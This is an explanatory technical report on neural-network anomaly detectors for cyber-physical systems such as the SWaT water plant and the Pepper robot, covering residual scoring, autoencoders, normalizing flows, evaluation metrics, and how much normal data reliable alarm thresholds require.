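# Deep neural networks that detect anomalies in plants and robots: how much training data they need and why their alarms are hard to explain

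## What these detectors watch and how they raise an alarm

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers control through sensors and actuators, such as a water works, power grid, assembly line or robot. These systems can fail through wear, mistakes in their control programs and, now that most are networked, attacks. Anomaly detection tries to catch such problems early by comparing what the system is doing with what it normally does. Much recent work uses deep neural networks for this comparison, training them on recordings of normal behaviour. Two common complaints are that the networks need a lot of data and computing to train and that their alarms are hard to explain.

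### One water tank

*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore. Its first stage stores raw water in a tank. A motorised valve (MV-101) lets water in, a pump (P-101) sends it to the next stage, and a sensor (LIT-101) measures the level. A controller, a small industrial computer, reads the level and sends commands to the valve and the pump, which are called actuators. A supervisory computer shows operators the state of the plant, and a server stores every value.

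Detectors rarely monitor the physical process directly. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2020), reports that most studies use the values that reach the controller and the commands that leave it. Those values can be false, as in one of the attacks that Goh and colleagues staged. They shut the pump off and held the reported water level at 700 mm for twelve minutes to try to make the tank overflow. The level took nearly two hours to settle back into its usual cycle.

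Upper and lower limits on the level would miss an attack like this whenever the false value is one that the tank normally passes through. The attack shows only in the combination of readings, because the reported level stays constant while water is running in. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) argue in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* that faults like this, in which each sensor is within its own range but the combination is wrong, matter most for maintenance. Detectors watch many variables together mainly to catch such faults.

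### Normal behaviour comes in many kinds

A time series is the stored values of one variable in time order. SWaT's record contains 51 time series, sampled together once a second. A detector compares a short stretch of recent readings, called the window, with a nominal model, a learned description of how the system behaves when nothing is wrong.

A system can run normally in several ways, called operating modes. A water plant, for example, starts up, filters, and occasionally runs water backwards through its filters to clean them (backwash). Readings that are ordinary in one mode may be alarming in another. Nobody logs the modes, so Apartsin and Aperstein estimated their number by fitting clusters to normal recordings. For SWaT the best fit had 25 clusters. This count is rough because the clusters overlap a good deal (they scored 0.29 on a scale where 1 means clean separation), but it is well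 above one. Machines spend most of their time in a few steady modes, so even a very long recording can hold hardly any examples of a rare one such as start-up, which is easy to mistake for a fault.

The detectors discussed here work online, meaning they decide as each reading arrives, without seeing later ones. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" differently, for models that keep learning from each new reading. A detector can be online in the first sense even if its network has not changed since training.

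### Why nobody trains on examples of faults

Apartsin and Aperstein point out that engineers almost never have a representative collection of labelled faults, which would let them train an ordinary classifier to tell faulty readings from normal ones, because real faults are rare and the few on record seldom cover the ways a system can fail. Staging more faults is risky. Luo and colleagues note that a deliberate malfunction in a car or medical device could injure someone, so researchers tend to make up anomalies by hand.

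Attacks are no easier to list, because an attacker can choose the method, the component and the moment. Goh and colleagues treat the number of possible scenarios as infinite. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of attacks on the readings into slow drift, sudden spikes, oscillation, repetition of earlier patterns, and excessive switching of pumps and valves. A classifier trained only on spikes won't necessarily recognise drift.

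The usual approach is therefore to train on recordings assumed to be normal and to treat any departure from them as suspect. In this report, "unsupervised" refers to this approach. Moriano and colleagues call training on the same kind of data semi-supervised, and Brigato, Sartea and colleagues (2021) call it one-class classification in *Exploiting Time Dynamics for One-Class and Open-Set Anomaly Detection*.

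### From window to alarm

As a demonstration, Luo and colleagues ran the whole procedure on the level of SWaT's raw water tank. They rescaled the readings to lie between 0 and 1 and trained a small neural network to predict the next reading from the previous 60, which covered one minute of plant time. The predicted and measured levels nearly matched during normal running. On data where an attacker had falsified the level, the errors were large enough for a simple cut-off to separate the attack from normal running.

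In symbols, let *x* be the measured value of a variable at time *t* and *x̂* the value that the nominal model predicts from the window. The residual is the difference between them:

*r* = *x* − *x̂*

With *K* variables there are *K* residuals at every moment, and the detector has to boil them down to one number, the anomaly score. Brigato and colleagues take the mean of the squares:

*s* = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² + … + *r*ₖ²) / *K*

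An alarm goes off when *s* exceeds a threshold, which they set from the scores that the network produces on normal data.

As an invented example, suppose the valve is open, the pump is off, and the level has risen by half a millimetre a second over the last minute, from 650 to 679.5 mm. The model predicts 680 mm next. If the sensor reads 680.2, the residual is 0.2 and the score, with only this variable, is 0.04. If an attacker makes the sensor read 700 instead, the residual is 20 and the score is 400. Any sensible threshold would lie between those two scores.

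If the false reading stays at 700 for the next minute, the window contains only 700s, and a model that receives only the level may well predict another 700. The residual then shrinks to almost nothing while the tank keeps filling. Luo and colleagues describe this weakness, saying that the detectors respond to sudden changes and may treat the long flat middle of an attack as normal. A slow attack may never produce a sudden change. *DAICS* (2020), a paper that proposes a detector for industrial plants, describes a SWaT attack that lowered a reported level by 0.5 mm a second for seven minutes. The reading fell 210 mm in total, but only half a millimetre from one second to the next. A model that also receives data on the inflow and the pump has a better chance of detecting both kinds of attack, because a still or falling level does not fit with water coming in.

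### Counting hits and mistakes

Researchers test a detector by running it on recordings in which they know when the attacks happened, and counting how often it is right and wrong. The table below gives made-up results for 1,000 readings, 120 of them taken during attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 90 (true positives) | 30 (misses) |
| Normal | 10 (false alarms) | 870 (true negatives) |

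Precision is the share of alarms that were right, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Recall is the share of attacked readings that set off an alarm, here 90 out of 120, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.82, and is low whenever either is low. Accuracy would be a poor guide because a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify about 88% of the readings correctly, compared with about 96% for this one.

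The proportions in the table are close to SWaT's. *DKD-KAN* (2026), which tests an intrusion detector on the plant's attack recordings, gives the share of attacked readings as 12.14%, which is high for a water plant. Suppose the same detector, with the same rate of false alarms on normal readings, were used where attacks were a hundred times rarer. Recall would stay at 0.75, but precision would fall from 0.90 to about 0.07, because there would be many more normal readings, and so more false alarms, for each attacked reading. A good F1 on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how often an operator will respond to a false alarm.

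Precision also trades off against recall. When Brigato and colleagues raised the threshold of one of their networks on recordings from a robot, precision rose from 0.85 to 0.97 and recall fell from 0.95 to 0.28. It can also be hard to tell from a single F1 which attacks a method detects well. Kampourakis and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on labelled SWaT windows and got an average F1 of 85% when it only had to separate attack from normal. The same kind of classifier scored 38% when it also had to identify the type of behaviour.

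None of these figures measures detection delay, the time between the start of the trouble and the first alarm. In the twelve-minute attack on the tank, a detector that flags the last nine minutes has the same recall as one that flags the first nine, but it leaves little time to stop the overflow. Luo and colleagues found that almost no study had measured how quickly its detector responds.

### The water plant and the robot

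Two sets of recordings appear often in this literature. The better known comes from SWaT, which treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, from intake through chemical dosing, fine filtration, ultraviolet light and reverse osmosis to storage. It has 51 variables, which *DAICS* counts as 25 sensors and 26 actuators. Some carry little information, because several of the pumps are backups and one had not yet been installed.

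The main recordings date from December 2015. Goh and colleagues ran the plant continuously for eleven days, which they describe as seven days of normal running followed by four with attacks. The files are split more evenly. Luo and colleagues report 496,800 readings for the normal part, which is five and three quarter days at one reading a second, and the attack part has about 450,000, or a little over five days. The run began with empty tanks, and the first tank took about five hours to fill, so the normal file contains a single start-up.

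Goh and colleagues report 36 attacks, of which 26 hit a single point in a single stage. iTrust, the operator, lists 41 on its own page about the data, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Goh and colleagues say the attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, but *DAICS* reports that the longest lasted nine hours. iTrust has since released further recordings, including a run of more than 100 hours without attacks in December 2023, but most people still study the 2015 version.

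The other set comes from Pepper, a humanoid robot that SoftBank Robotics built to interact with people. It has 256 variables, including joint positions, wheel speeds, laser distances, motor temperatures and the state of the robot's lights. In the attacks, someone else takes control of the lights, joints or wheels. *Explainable Online Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems via Causal Discovery* (Meli, 2024) lists 14,000 time points of nominal behaviour and 4,244 under attack. The second label seems to be a mistake, because the 4,244 are also normal records, kept back from training to test for false alarms, and the attack recordings are separate.

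SWaT's data is repetitive, as Brigato and colleagues remark, while the behaviour of a robot such as Pepper varies a good deal from one moment to the next. Yet Pepper's training set has about one thirty-fifth as many time points as SWaT's, with five times as many variables. If these networks need huge training sets, that need should be visible in their results on Pepper.

### The two complaints

Meli writes that for neural detectors "large training data and time are typically required", and that explaining an alarm well enough to find its root cause "is still a challenge". As a remedy, Meli proposes a detector that watches for broken causal links between variables. Meli supports both criticisms by citing the survey by Luo and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent, and most of the evidence comes from the survey.

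The survey by Luo and colleagues is fairly specific about the expense of these detectors. The computers inside a plant or vehicle usually cannot run deep networks, so somebody has to buy dedicated hardware. Specialists also have to find workable settings for each network and retrain it as the system changes. The survey is much vaguer about how much data the detectors need. Luo and colleagues write that the methods need a large volume of high-quality data, but they give no minimum and then describe other difficulties: plants change after the recording, labels are missing, and the anomalies used for testing are artificial. In their own trials on SWaT, they varied the number of layers in the network (two seemed to do best on unseen data) but not the amount of training data. The claim that these detectors need large training sets is therefore so far an assertion, which someone would have to test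 by training the same detector on less data.

An unexplained alarm can be hard to trust and hard to act on. A person can look at a photograph and see whether a network was right to find a cat in it, but an operator who gets an alarm from a water plant must go through the system's logs to learn whether it was an attack or a false alarm. Even a correct alarm may not show what needs repair. Luo and colleagues give the example of an abnormal chemical level, which could come from the inflow, the outflow or the dosing, each with its own remedy. Meli adds that unless maintenance crews know the source of an alarm, they cannot use it to replace a part before it fails.

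"No explanation" is a little too strong, though, even on the survey's own evidence. In a second trial, Luo and colleagues trained a network on the relations between 20 SWaT sensors, and under attack the errors were large for some pairs of sensors and small for others. Ranking variables by their share in an alarm, known as attribution, is therefore possible in principle, because these separate errors exist before the detector merges them into one score. But the operator wants the root cause, the component or event that set the trouble off, and it need not be at the top of such a ranking. In another of SWaT's attacks, Goh and colleagues falsified the level reading of a later tank, and the controller responded by running a pump that should have been off, so the pump behaved abnormally although it had no fault.

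## How a neural network learns normal behaviour from recordings

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and a training program runs through the recordings many times, adjusting them a little at each step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. Nobody has labelled the recordings, so the right answer has to come from the recordings themselves. It is usually either the next reading or the window of readings that the network has just received.

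### Predicting the next reading

Let *x*(*t*) be the list of all *K* readings at time *t*, and let the window hold the last *w* of these lists. A predicting network *f* computes

*x̂*(*t*+1) = *f*( *x*(*t*−*w*+1), …, *x*(*t*) )

and its loss is the sum of the squared residuals, averaged over the recording:

loss = ‖ *x*(*t*+1) − *x̂*(*t*+1) ‖²

*M²AD* (2025), which proposes a detector for machines with many sensors, uses this loss. The network receives sensor readings and status signals, but only the sensor readings count towards the loss.

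Because the loss squares the errors, a network minimises it by predicting the average of what followed similar windows in training. Eiteneuer and Niggemann (2018), in *LSTM for Model-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that this works as long as the recordings contain enough examples of each kind of situation for a sensible average.

Eiteneuer and Niggemann tested the method on a simulated tank that drains constantly and refills through a valve whenever the level gets low. Their network had to predict the outflow, which depends on the water level, using only whether the valve was open or closed. After training, a number in the network's internal memory rose and fell with the water level, although the data had never included the level. They then simulated a blockage that cut the outflow by a quarter. The first readings after the blockage were still within the usual range,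 so fixed limits would have missed them. But they were too low for that point in the cycle, so the residual, the difference between the predicted and measured outflow, jumped at once.

An error of a given size can be alarming in a quiet phase and ordinary in a noisy one. Eiteneuer and Niggemann therefore had the network predict a standard deviation *σ* along with each value, and changed the loss to

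loss = Σ [ ( (*x* − *x̂*) / *σ* )² + 2 log *σ* ]

With the first term alone, the network could bring the loss close to zero by making every *σ* very large. The second term increases the loss as *σ* grows. The detector then measures each residual in units of *σ*.

### Compressing a window and rebuilding it

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns the window *X* into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the window from the code alone. The loss is the squared difference between the window and its reconstruction:

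loss = ‖ *X* − *X̂* ‖²

In *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection* (Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2016), the encoder processes the window one reading at a time and updates an internal memory. The final state of that memory is the code, from which the decoder reconstructs the readings in reverse order. To reconstruct a window from a short code, the two networks have to use regularities in the normal data, such as a tank filling while its valve is open. They should therefore reconstruct a window less accurately when it breaks those regularities.

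An autoencoder reconstructs its input, so it doesn't need the future to be predictable. Malhotra and colleagues compared one with an earlier predicting network on recordings from an engine whose operator kept changing the controls, which made even the next moment hard to predict. The predicting network reached a precision of 0.03 and a recall of 0.07, while the autoencoder reached 0.96 and 0.18. On more predictable machines, the predicting network did better. The autoencoder has an easier task because its input includes the reading it has to judge, but this also means it may reproduce a bad reading and so miss the anomaly.

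### Scoring by likelihood

Some networks calculate how probable a reading is. The variational autoencoder is the best known, and Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024), in *TeVAE*, use one to check car powertrains on a test bench. Its encoder gives a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for each number in the code, and training draws the code *z* at random from that range:

*z* = *μ* + *ε* · *σ*, with *ε* drawn from a standard normal distribution

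Writing the draw this way keeps all the randomness in *ε*, so the training program can still work out how a small change in *μ* or *σ* would alter the result. Training then maximises

E[ log *p*(*X* | *z*) ] − *D*( *q*(*z* | *X*) ‖ *p*(*z*) )

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the actual window, over random draws of the code. If the decoder's spread is fixed, maximising this term amounts to minimising the squared reconstruction error. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this window, *q*(*z* | *X*), is from a fixed reference *p*(*z*), usually a standard normal. For one number in the code it works out as

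½ ( *μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − log *σ*² )

This is zero when *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 1, which makes the code pure noise with no information about the window. The second term therefore penalises storing information in the code. The network can store a detail there only if the detail improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to this penalty. In TeVAE the decoder also gives a mean and a standard deviation for every reading, and the anomaly score is the negative log-probability of the actual readings given those means and standard deviations.

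The objective of a variational autoencoder is only a lower bound on the log-probability of the window. Normalizing flows calculate a log-probability exactly. Baumgartner, Langseth and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Conditioned Normalizing Flows for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, train a reversible function *g* that turns normal readings *x* into numbers *u* that follow a standard normal distribution. The probability of a reading follows from the change-of-variables formula:

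log *p*(*x*) = log *p*ᵤ( *g*(*x*) ) + log | det *J*(*x*) |

The first part measures how ordinary *u* is. In the second, *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, and its determinant corrects for how *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. With a single variable and *g*(*x*) = (*x* − *m*)/*s*, the formula gives −½((*x* − *m*)/*s*)² − log *s* plus a constant. Apart from the constant, multiplying this by −2 gives the loss that Eiteneuer and Niggemann used, with *m* as the prediction and *s* as the predicted spread, so their predictor is in effect a very simple flow.

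Real flows chain many steps. In each step, half of the variables pass through unchanged, and a small network uses them and the recent past to compute how much to scale and shift the other half. The halves then swap roles. These steps are easy to reverse, and their determinants are easy to compute. A flow is more flexible than a predictor with a bell-shaped error, but flagging low-probability data can still miss anomalies. On artificial test series, Baumgartner and colleagues found that changes in mean, variance or trend were harder for their flows to detect than other kinds of anomaly.

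### What each architecture takes for granted

Several kinds of network can perform each of these tasks, and each kind has assumptions built into its structure. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) call these assumptions inductive biases in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*.

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each input to each unit, so it assumes almost nothing about how the inputs are related. If a valve opens ten seconds into one window and forty seconds into another, the layer has to learn the two cases separately.

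A recurrent network applies the same function at every time step and carries a memory from one step to the next. This design is based on the assumptions that the same rules hold at all times and that a memory of fixed size can sum up the relevant past. It suits a tank, because the tank's level reflects everything that has flowed in and out. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves the memory, which helps it learn from events many steps back.

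Temporal convolutional networks slide a short filter along the window. This design relies on useful patterns being local and looking the same wherever they occur. Stacking layers extends how far back the network can reach, but events before that point have no influence on its output.

In an attention network, each time step produces three lists of numbers, a query *Q*, a key *K* and a value *V*. The network compares every query with every key and uses the results as weights for averaging the values:

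output = softmax( *Q* *K*ᵀ / √*d* ) *V*

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. Any step can therefore draw directly on any other, however far apart. Attention by itself ignores the order of the steps, so designers add a code for each step's position. Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, also test the iTransformer, which applies attention across variables instead of time steps and so focuses on how the sensors relate to one another.

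Graph networks assume that each variable depends directly on only a few others. The best-known example is the Graph Deviation Network, from *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021). It treats every variable as a node and learns which nodes to connect. It then predicts each variable from the recent history of its neighbours, as *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) describes. This approach suits a water works, where a pump affects the tanks next to it much more directly than equipment three stages away.

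A network can also ignore the relations between variables. The best model overall in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a separate small autoencoder for each variable. Garg and colleagues suggest that networks which model time and variables together can pick up accidental correlations. The test data are another likely reason, because they judged that SWaT and four of their other datasets contain mostly anomalies in which a variable departs from its own history. They found no open data known to contain anomalies in which every variable looks normal by itself and only the relation between them is wrong. The usual tests are therefore a poor measure of how well a network finds such faults, which Apartsin and Aperstein argue matter most for maintenance.

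### From many residuals to one score

Taking the mean of the squared residuals works badly when a level in millimetres sits next to a valve position of 0 or 1, because the level dominates. The Graph Deviation Network therefore rescales each absolute residual by what is typical for that variable, and takes the largest result as the score:

*a*ᵢ = ( |*r*ᵢ| − medianᵢ ) / IQRᵢ, *s* = max *a*ᵢ

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the values. Outliers barely affect it or the median. This scoring method is still in use, for instance in *Periodic Graph-Enhanced Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detector* (2025).

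One of the scores that Garg and colleagues tested fits a normal distribution to each variable's training errors, works out the probability *p* of an error at least as large as the current one, and sums −log *p* over all the variables. If 44 variables all have errors one standard deviation above their means, the sum is about 81. If one variable's error is six standard deviations above its mean and the other 43 are exactly at their means, the sum is only about 51. Taking the maximum instead of the sum would rank the second case higher. The sum therefore suits a disturbance that affects many variables slightly, while the maximum suits a single broken sensor.

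Neither rule takes account of how residuals normally move together. For example, suppose a full pipe with no branches has a flow meter at each end, so the same water passes both. The flow varies with demand. Each meter averages 50 litres a minute with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between them is 0.98. A crude nominal model always predicts 50 for both. If the meters read 56 and 44, each is only 1.2 standard deviations from its average, within its usual range. But the readings can't differ by 12 litres a minute unless the pipe leaks or a meter is wrong.

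Malhotra and colleagues use a score that can deal with this. They estimate the mean *m* and the covariance matrix *Σ* of the errors *e* on normal data, and compute

*s* = ( *e* − *m* )ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ ( *e* − *m* )

For two signed residuals with mean zero, each divided by its standard deviation to give *z*₁ and *z*₂, and with correlation *ρ*, this becomes

*s* = ( *z*₁² − 2*ρ* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂² ) / ( 1 − *ρ*² )

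| Readings | Residuals | Mean of squares | Score with covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 and 56 | 6 and 6 | 36 | 1.5 |
| 56 and 44 | 6 and −6 | 36 | 144 |

The mean of squares is the same for an ordinary busy moment and an impossible one. With the covariance, the impossible pair scores about a hundred times higher, but only if the values keep their signs. Malhotra and colleagues take absolute values first, which would turn 6 and −6 into 6 and 6 and hide the fault.

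A better nominal model could also catch it. Suppose the network predicts the second meter's reading from the first, with errors that have a standard deviation of about 1. For a first reading of 56, it predicts 55.9. The actual reading of 44 is then about 12 standard deviations too low, which even a simple score would detect. The detector has to include the relation between the meters, either in the network or in the way it combines the residuals.

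### The same scheme with a linear map

Principal component analysis (PCA) is much older than deep learning and fits the same scheme. It finds the directions in which normal readings vary most, called components, and keeps the first *d* of them. In the notation of Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, with the average already subtracted from the readings, the encoder multiplies a row of readings *x* by a matrix *V* whose columns are the components, and the decoder multiplies by its transpose:

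*x̂* = *x* *V* *V*ᵀ

The residuals and the score are computed as before. An autoencoder without non-linear steps, trained to its minimum loss, keeps the same directions as PCA.

For the two flow meters, PCA needs only one component, the direction in which both readings rise and fall together. It rebuilds readings of 56 and 56 exactly, but it rebuilds 56 and 44 as 50 and 50. This leaves residuals of 6 and −6, whereas normal running leaves almost none. PCA cannot represent a curved relation, such as the one between the level of a tank and its outflow, which grows with the square root of the level. It also ignores the order of events unless it receives whole windows instead of single readings.

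The two kinds of model differ enormously in size. Take a system with 44 variables and an LSTM layer with 256 units. Each unit receives the 44 readings, the 256 outputs of the previous time step and a constant, and it needs four sets of weights, three for its gates and one for the new content of its memory. That makes

4 × 256 × (44 + 256 + 1) = 308,224 weights

PCA with ten components has 44 × 10 = 440 weights, about 700 times fewer. Many detectors are larger still. By the same arithmetic, the LSTM layers in TeVAE's encoder alone have about 4.8 million weights, though the model takes only 13 variables.

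The weight count doesn't show that the LSTM needs 700 times as much data. An LSTM uses the same weights at every time step, so a window of 60 readings provides 60 occasions to adjust them. A fully connected layer of 256 units on the same window would have about 676,000 weights, each tied to one position in the window. Battaglia and colleagues note that built-in assumptions often reduce the amount of data a network needs but make it less flexible, and that assumptions which don't fit the data make the results worse. Measures that the weight count leaves out, such as stopping training once the error on held-back recordings no longer falls, also limit overfitting.

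The number of readings is an equally poor guide to whether there is enough training data. SWaT's normal recording contains about 25 million values, but neighbouring seconds are nearly identical and the plant repeats the same cycles all day. Both the neural network and PCA need examples of each way of running the plant. A PCA model fitted only on data from filtering has no basis for judging whether backwash is normal, however few weights it has.

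### Why a nominal model can miss an anomaly

Training rewards a network for reproducing normal readings, but the basic loss does not penalise it for reproducing abnormal ones too. In the extreme case, the network simply copies its input, and *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) points out that such a network cannot detect anomalies. The short code is supposed to prevent copying, but information can sometimes get round it. Correia and colleagues describe a "bypass phenomenon", in which a network with attention sends most of its information past the code.

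Even an autoencoder with a very short code can miss anomalies. Bouman and Heskes proved that PCA and linear autoencoders perfectly reproduce some points that are arbitrarily far from all the training data. For example, if both flow meters read 500 litres a minute, ten times the normal flow, the one-component model rebuilds the pair without error because the two readings agree. An upper limit on either meter would catch this, so it is worth keeping such limits alongside a neural detector.

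Non-linear networks can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They found an artificial image that looked like none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Whether the problem appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, so a detector may work well after one training run and miss some anomalies after the next. The experiment used images, and how often the same thing happens with plant data is an open question.

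Operating modes make it harder to detect faults with PCA. Suppose a plant has two pumps that never run together, and the flow from whichever is running varies between 0 and 60 litres a minute. PCA needs two components to reproduce both modes, but it then reproduces every pair of flows, including the abnormal case where both pumps run at 50 litres a minute. With one component, it reproduces many normal readings badly, so they look like faults.

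In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) prove that any linear model that preserves all the modes must also preserve every mixture of them. A non-linear network can in principle preserve only the modes, but ordinary reconstruction training doesn't force it to. They propose also training on deliberately disturbed copies of normal data, with a loss that pushes the output towards the clean original and away from the disturbed copy. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance included in training.

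A network that predicts the next reading can also end up copying, because when readings arrive every second, repeating the last value is already a good forecast. The SWaT attack described earlier, in which a reported level falls by half a millimetre a second, therefore produces only tiny residuals. The false readings soon fill the input window, and the network then bases its forecasts on them.

One solution is to withhold the suspect readings from the network. Eiteneuer and Niggemann did this with a year of electricity use at a Dutch research institute. Their network predicted demand using only signals that marked the start of each day and week. On a holiday, when demand doesn't rise in the morning as usual, a network that also receives recent demand can adjust its forecast as if the rise were merely late. Theirs didn't receive recent demand, and it detected the holidays sooner. The method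 works only where engineers can separate a system's inputs from its outputs, and a false input might still go undetected.

Forecasting further ahead may also help. LSTM-AD, a detector that *ODE* (2016) describes, predicts several steps at once, so it can compare each reading with forecasts made at several earlier moments. For the falling level, a forecast made from clean data 60 seconds earlier would differ from the reading by 30 mm. Longer-range forecasts are also less accurate in normal running, which would offset some of the gain.

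A slow deviation can also affect the scaling of the residuals. Garg and colleagues got better results overall when they rescaled residuals by their recent mean and spread, because the scores adapted to changes in the system. On one set of spacecraft recordings, however, this did worse than fixed scaling. The anomalies there lasted about 1,000 minutes on average and the rescaling period was 2,000 minutes, so a long anomaly could start to look typical. Baumgartner and colleagues found that one of their flows reacted late to an anomaly and then raised false alarms just after it ended, when its window was still full of abnormal readings.

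The opposite error is to flag something legitimate because it is rare. The Graph Deviation Network smooths its scores over time because abrupt but normal changes are hard to predict and cause spikes in the error. Smoothing does little for events that last for hours. Eiteneuer and Niggemann trained their electricity model on data from January to March and tested it on the rest of the year. It flagged all the holidays, as they wanted. It also flagged a Saturday on which demand looked much like that of a working day, and demand in summer was so far below the winter level that many readings crossed a lower threshold. None of these was a fault, and the holidays counted as anomalies only because the researchers had decided they should. A large residual means that the training data contained too little like the current situation, so it can't be used to distinguish an attack from people coming in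 on a Saturday.

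## How a score becomes an alarm

Without labelled attacks, the threshold has to be based on scores from normal recordings. The network should not have trained on those recordings, because it usually fits its training data better than new data, which makes its scores on the training data misleadingly low.

### Setting the threshold from normal scores

Correia and colleagues, whose detector checks car powertrains on a test bench, use the simplest rule. They take the highest score on held-out data:

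threshold = max( *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ )

They wanted very few false alarms, because each one stops the bench and wastes testing time. With this threshold, 92% of the alarms were correct and the detector found 57% of the anomalous test drives. The rule's weakness is that the threshold depends on a single reading. One glitch in the held-out data can raise it permanently, and a longer recording is more likely to contain a glitch.

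A quantile of the normal scores is a less fragile threshold. The engineer chooses a false-alarm rate *a* and sets the threshold so that only a share *a* of the normal scores exceed it. *FourStat* (2026), which proposes a detector with two autoencoders, lists this among the standard choices.

A rate that sounds low can still be a nuisance. At one reading a second there are 86,400 readings a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives

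86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86 false alarms a day,

or one every 17 minutes. To get down to one a week, *a* has to be 1 in 604,800. With 10,000 normal scores to go on, a share that small is a fraction of one score, and the quantile gives no answer.

Extreme value theory gets round this by extrapolating. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, trace it to the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Engineers then needed a dike height that the waves would almost never exceed, even if no wave on record had come close to it. For anomaly scores, the peaks-over-threshold method works like this:

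1. Choose a fairly high starting level *u*. Siffer and colleagues use the level that 2% of the scores exceed.
2. Take the *N* scores above *u*, out of *n* in all, and note by how much each exceeds it.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has a scale *β* and a shape *γ*, which describes how slowly the tail thins out.
4. Work out the level that a new score should exceed with probability *a*:

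threshold = *u* + (*β* / *γ*) × [ ( *a* *n* / *N* )^(−*γ*) − 1 ]

Suppose 200 of 10,000 normal scores are above *u* = 5, and the scale is 1. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 12.6 if the shape is 0, 16.4 if it is 0.1, and 22.9 if it is 0.2. With only 200 excesses, the estimate of the shape has a standard error of about 0.08. The method can therefore estimate a threshold for a rate ten times lower than 10,000 scores can show directly, but only roughly.

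Siffer and colleagues start with about 1,000 values and refit the curve as new ones arrive, leaving out any that raise an alarm. Their threshold came close to the true one on artificial random numbers that were independent of one another, but a plant's readings are not independent.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) applies the method more cautiously. It fits the curve to the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 of them (so at least 1,500 scores in all), and lets the threshold move by no more than 5% from one stretch of data to the next. Its target false-alarm rate is 1%, so it hardly extrapolates. At one reading a second, that rate would produce 864 false alarms a day.

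### How much normal data a guarantee takes

Conformal calibration assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. It needs a set of *n* normal scores that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and it ranks each new score *s* against them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute

*p* = ( 1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *s* ) / ( *n* + 1 )

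Their version treats low scores as suspicious, so the comparison here is reversed. The detector raises an alarm when *p* is no greater than *a*.

The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the new reading is normal, its score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is the highest is 1/(*n* + 1), the chance that it is among the top two is 2/(*n* + 1), and so on. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most *a*, however good or bad the network is.

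The same formula shows how much data the guarantee takes. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), when the new score beats every calibration score. An alarm can go off only if this is no greater than *a*, so

1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *a*, and therefore *n* ≥ 1/*a* − 1

With fewer calibration scores than that, no reading can raise an alarm, however extreme. In a simulation in *Beyond Validity* (2026), *p* could not go below 1/(*n* + 1), even though every anomaly was perfectly distinguishable from normal data. With exactly the minimum number of scores, the alarm goes off only when a new score is higher than every calibration score, which is the rule that Correia and colleagues use.

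| False alarms at one reading a second | False-alarm probability *a* | Calibration scores needed | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 17 minutes |
| 1 a day | 1 in 86,400 | 86,399 | 1 day |
| 1 a week | 1 in 604,800 | 604,799 | 1 week |
| 1 in six months | about 1 in 15.8 million | about 15.8 million | 6 months |

As the last column shows, an engineer needs about a week of normal recording, on top of the training data, to guarantee no more than one false alarm a week. Taking a reading every ten seconds instead of every second cuts the number of scores by a factor of ten, but the recording still has to last a week. SWaT's main normal recording is under six days long, and holding back a tenth of it gives 13.8 hours of calibration data. A conformal threshold set from that much data cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below one every 13.8 hours.

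Siffer and colleagues also object that thresholds of this kind need a huge sample to achieve very low false-alarm rates. Their method needs less data because it assumes a shape for the tail of the distribution.

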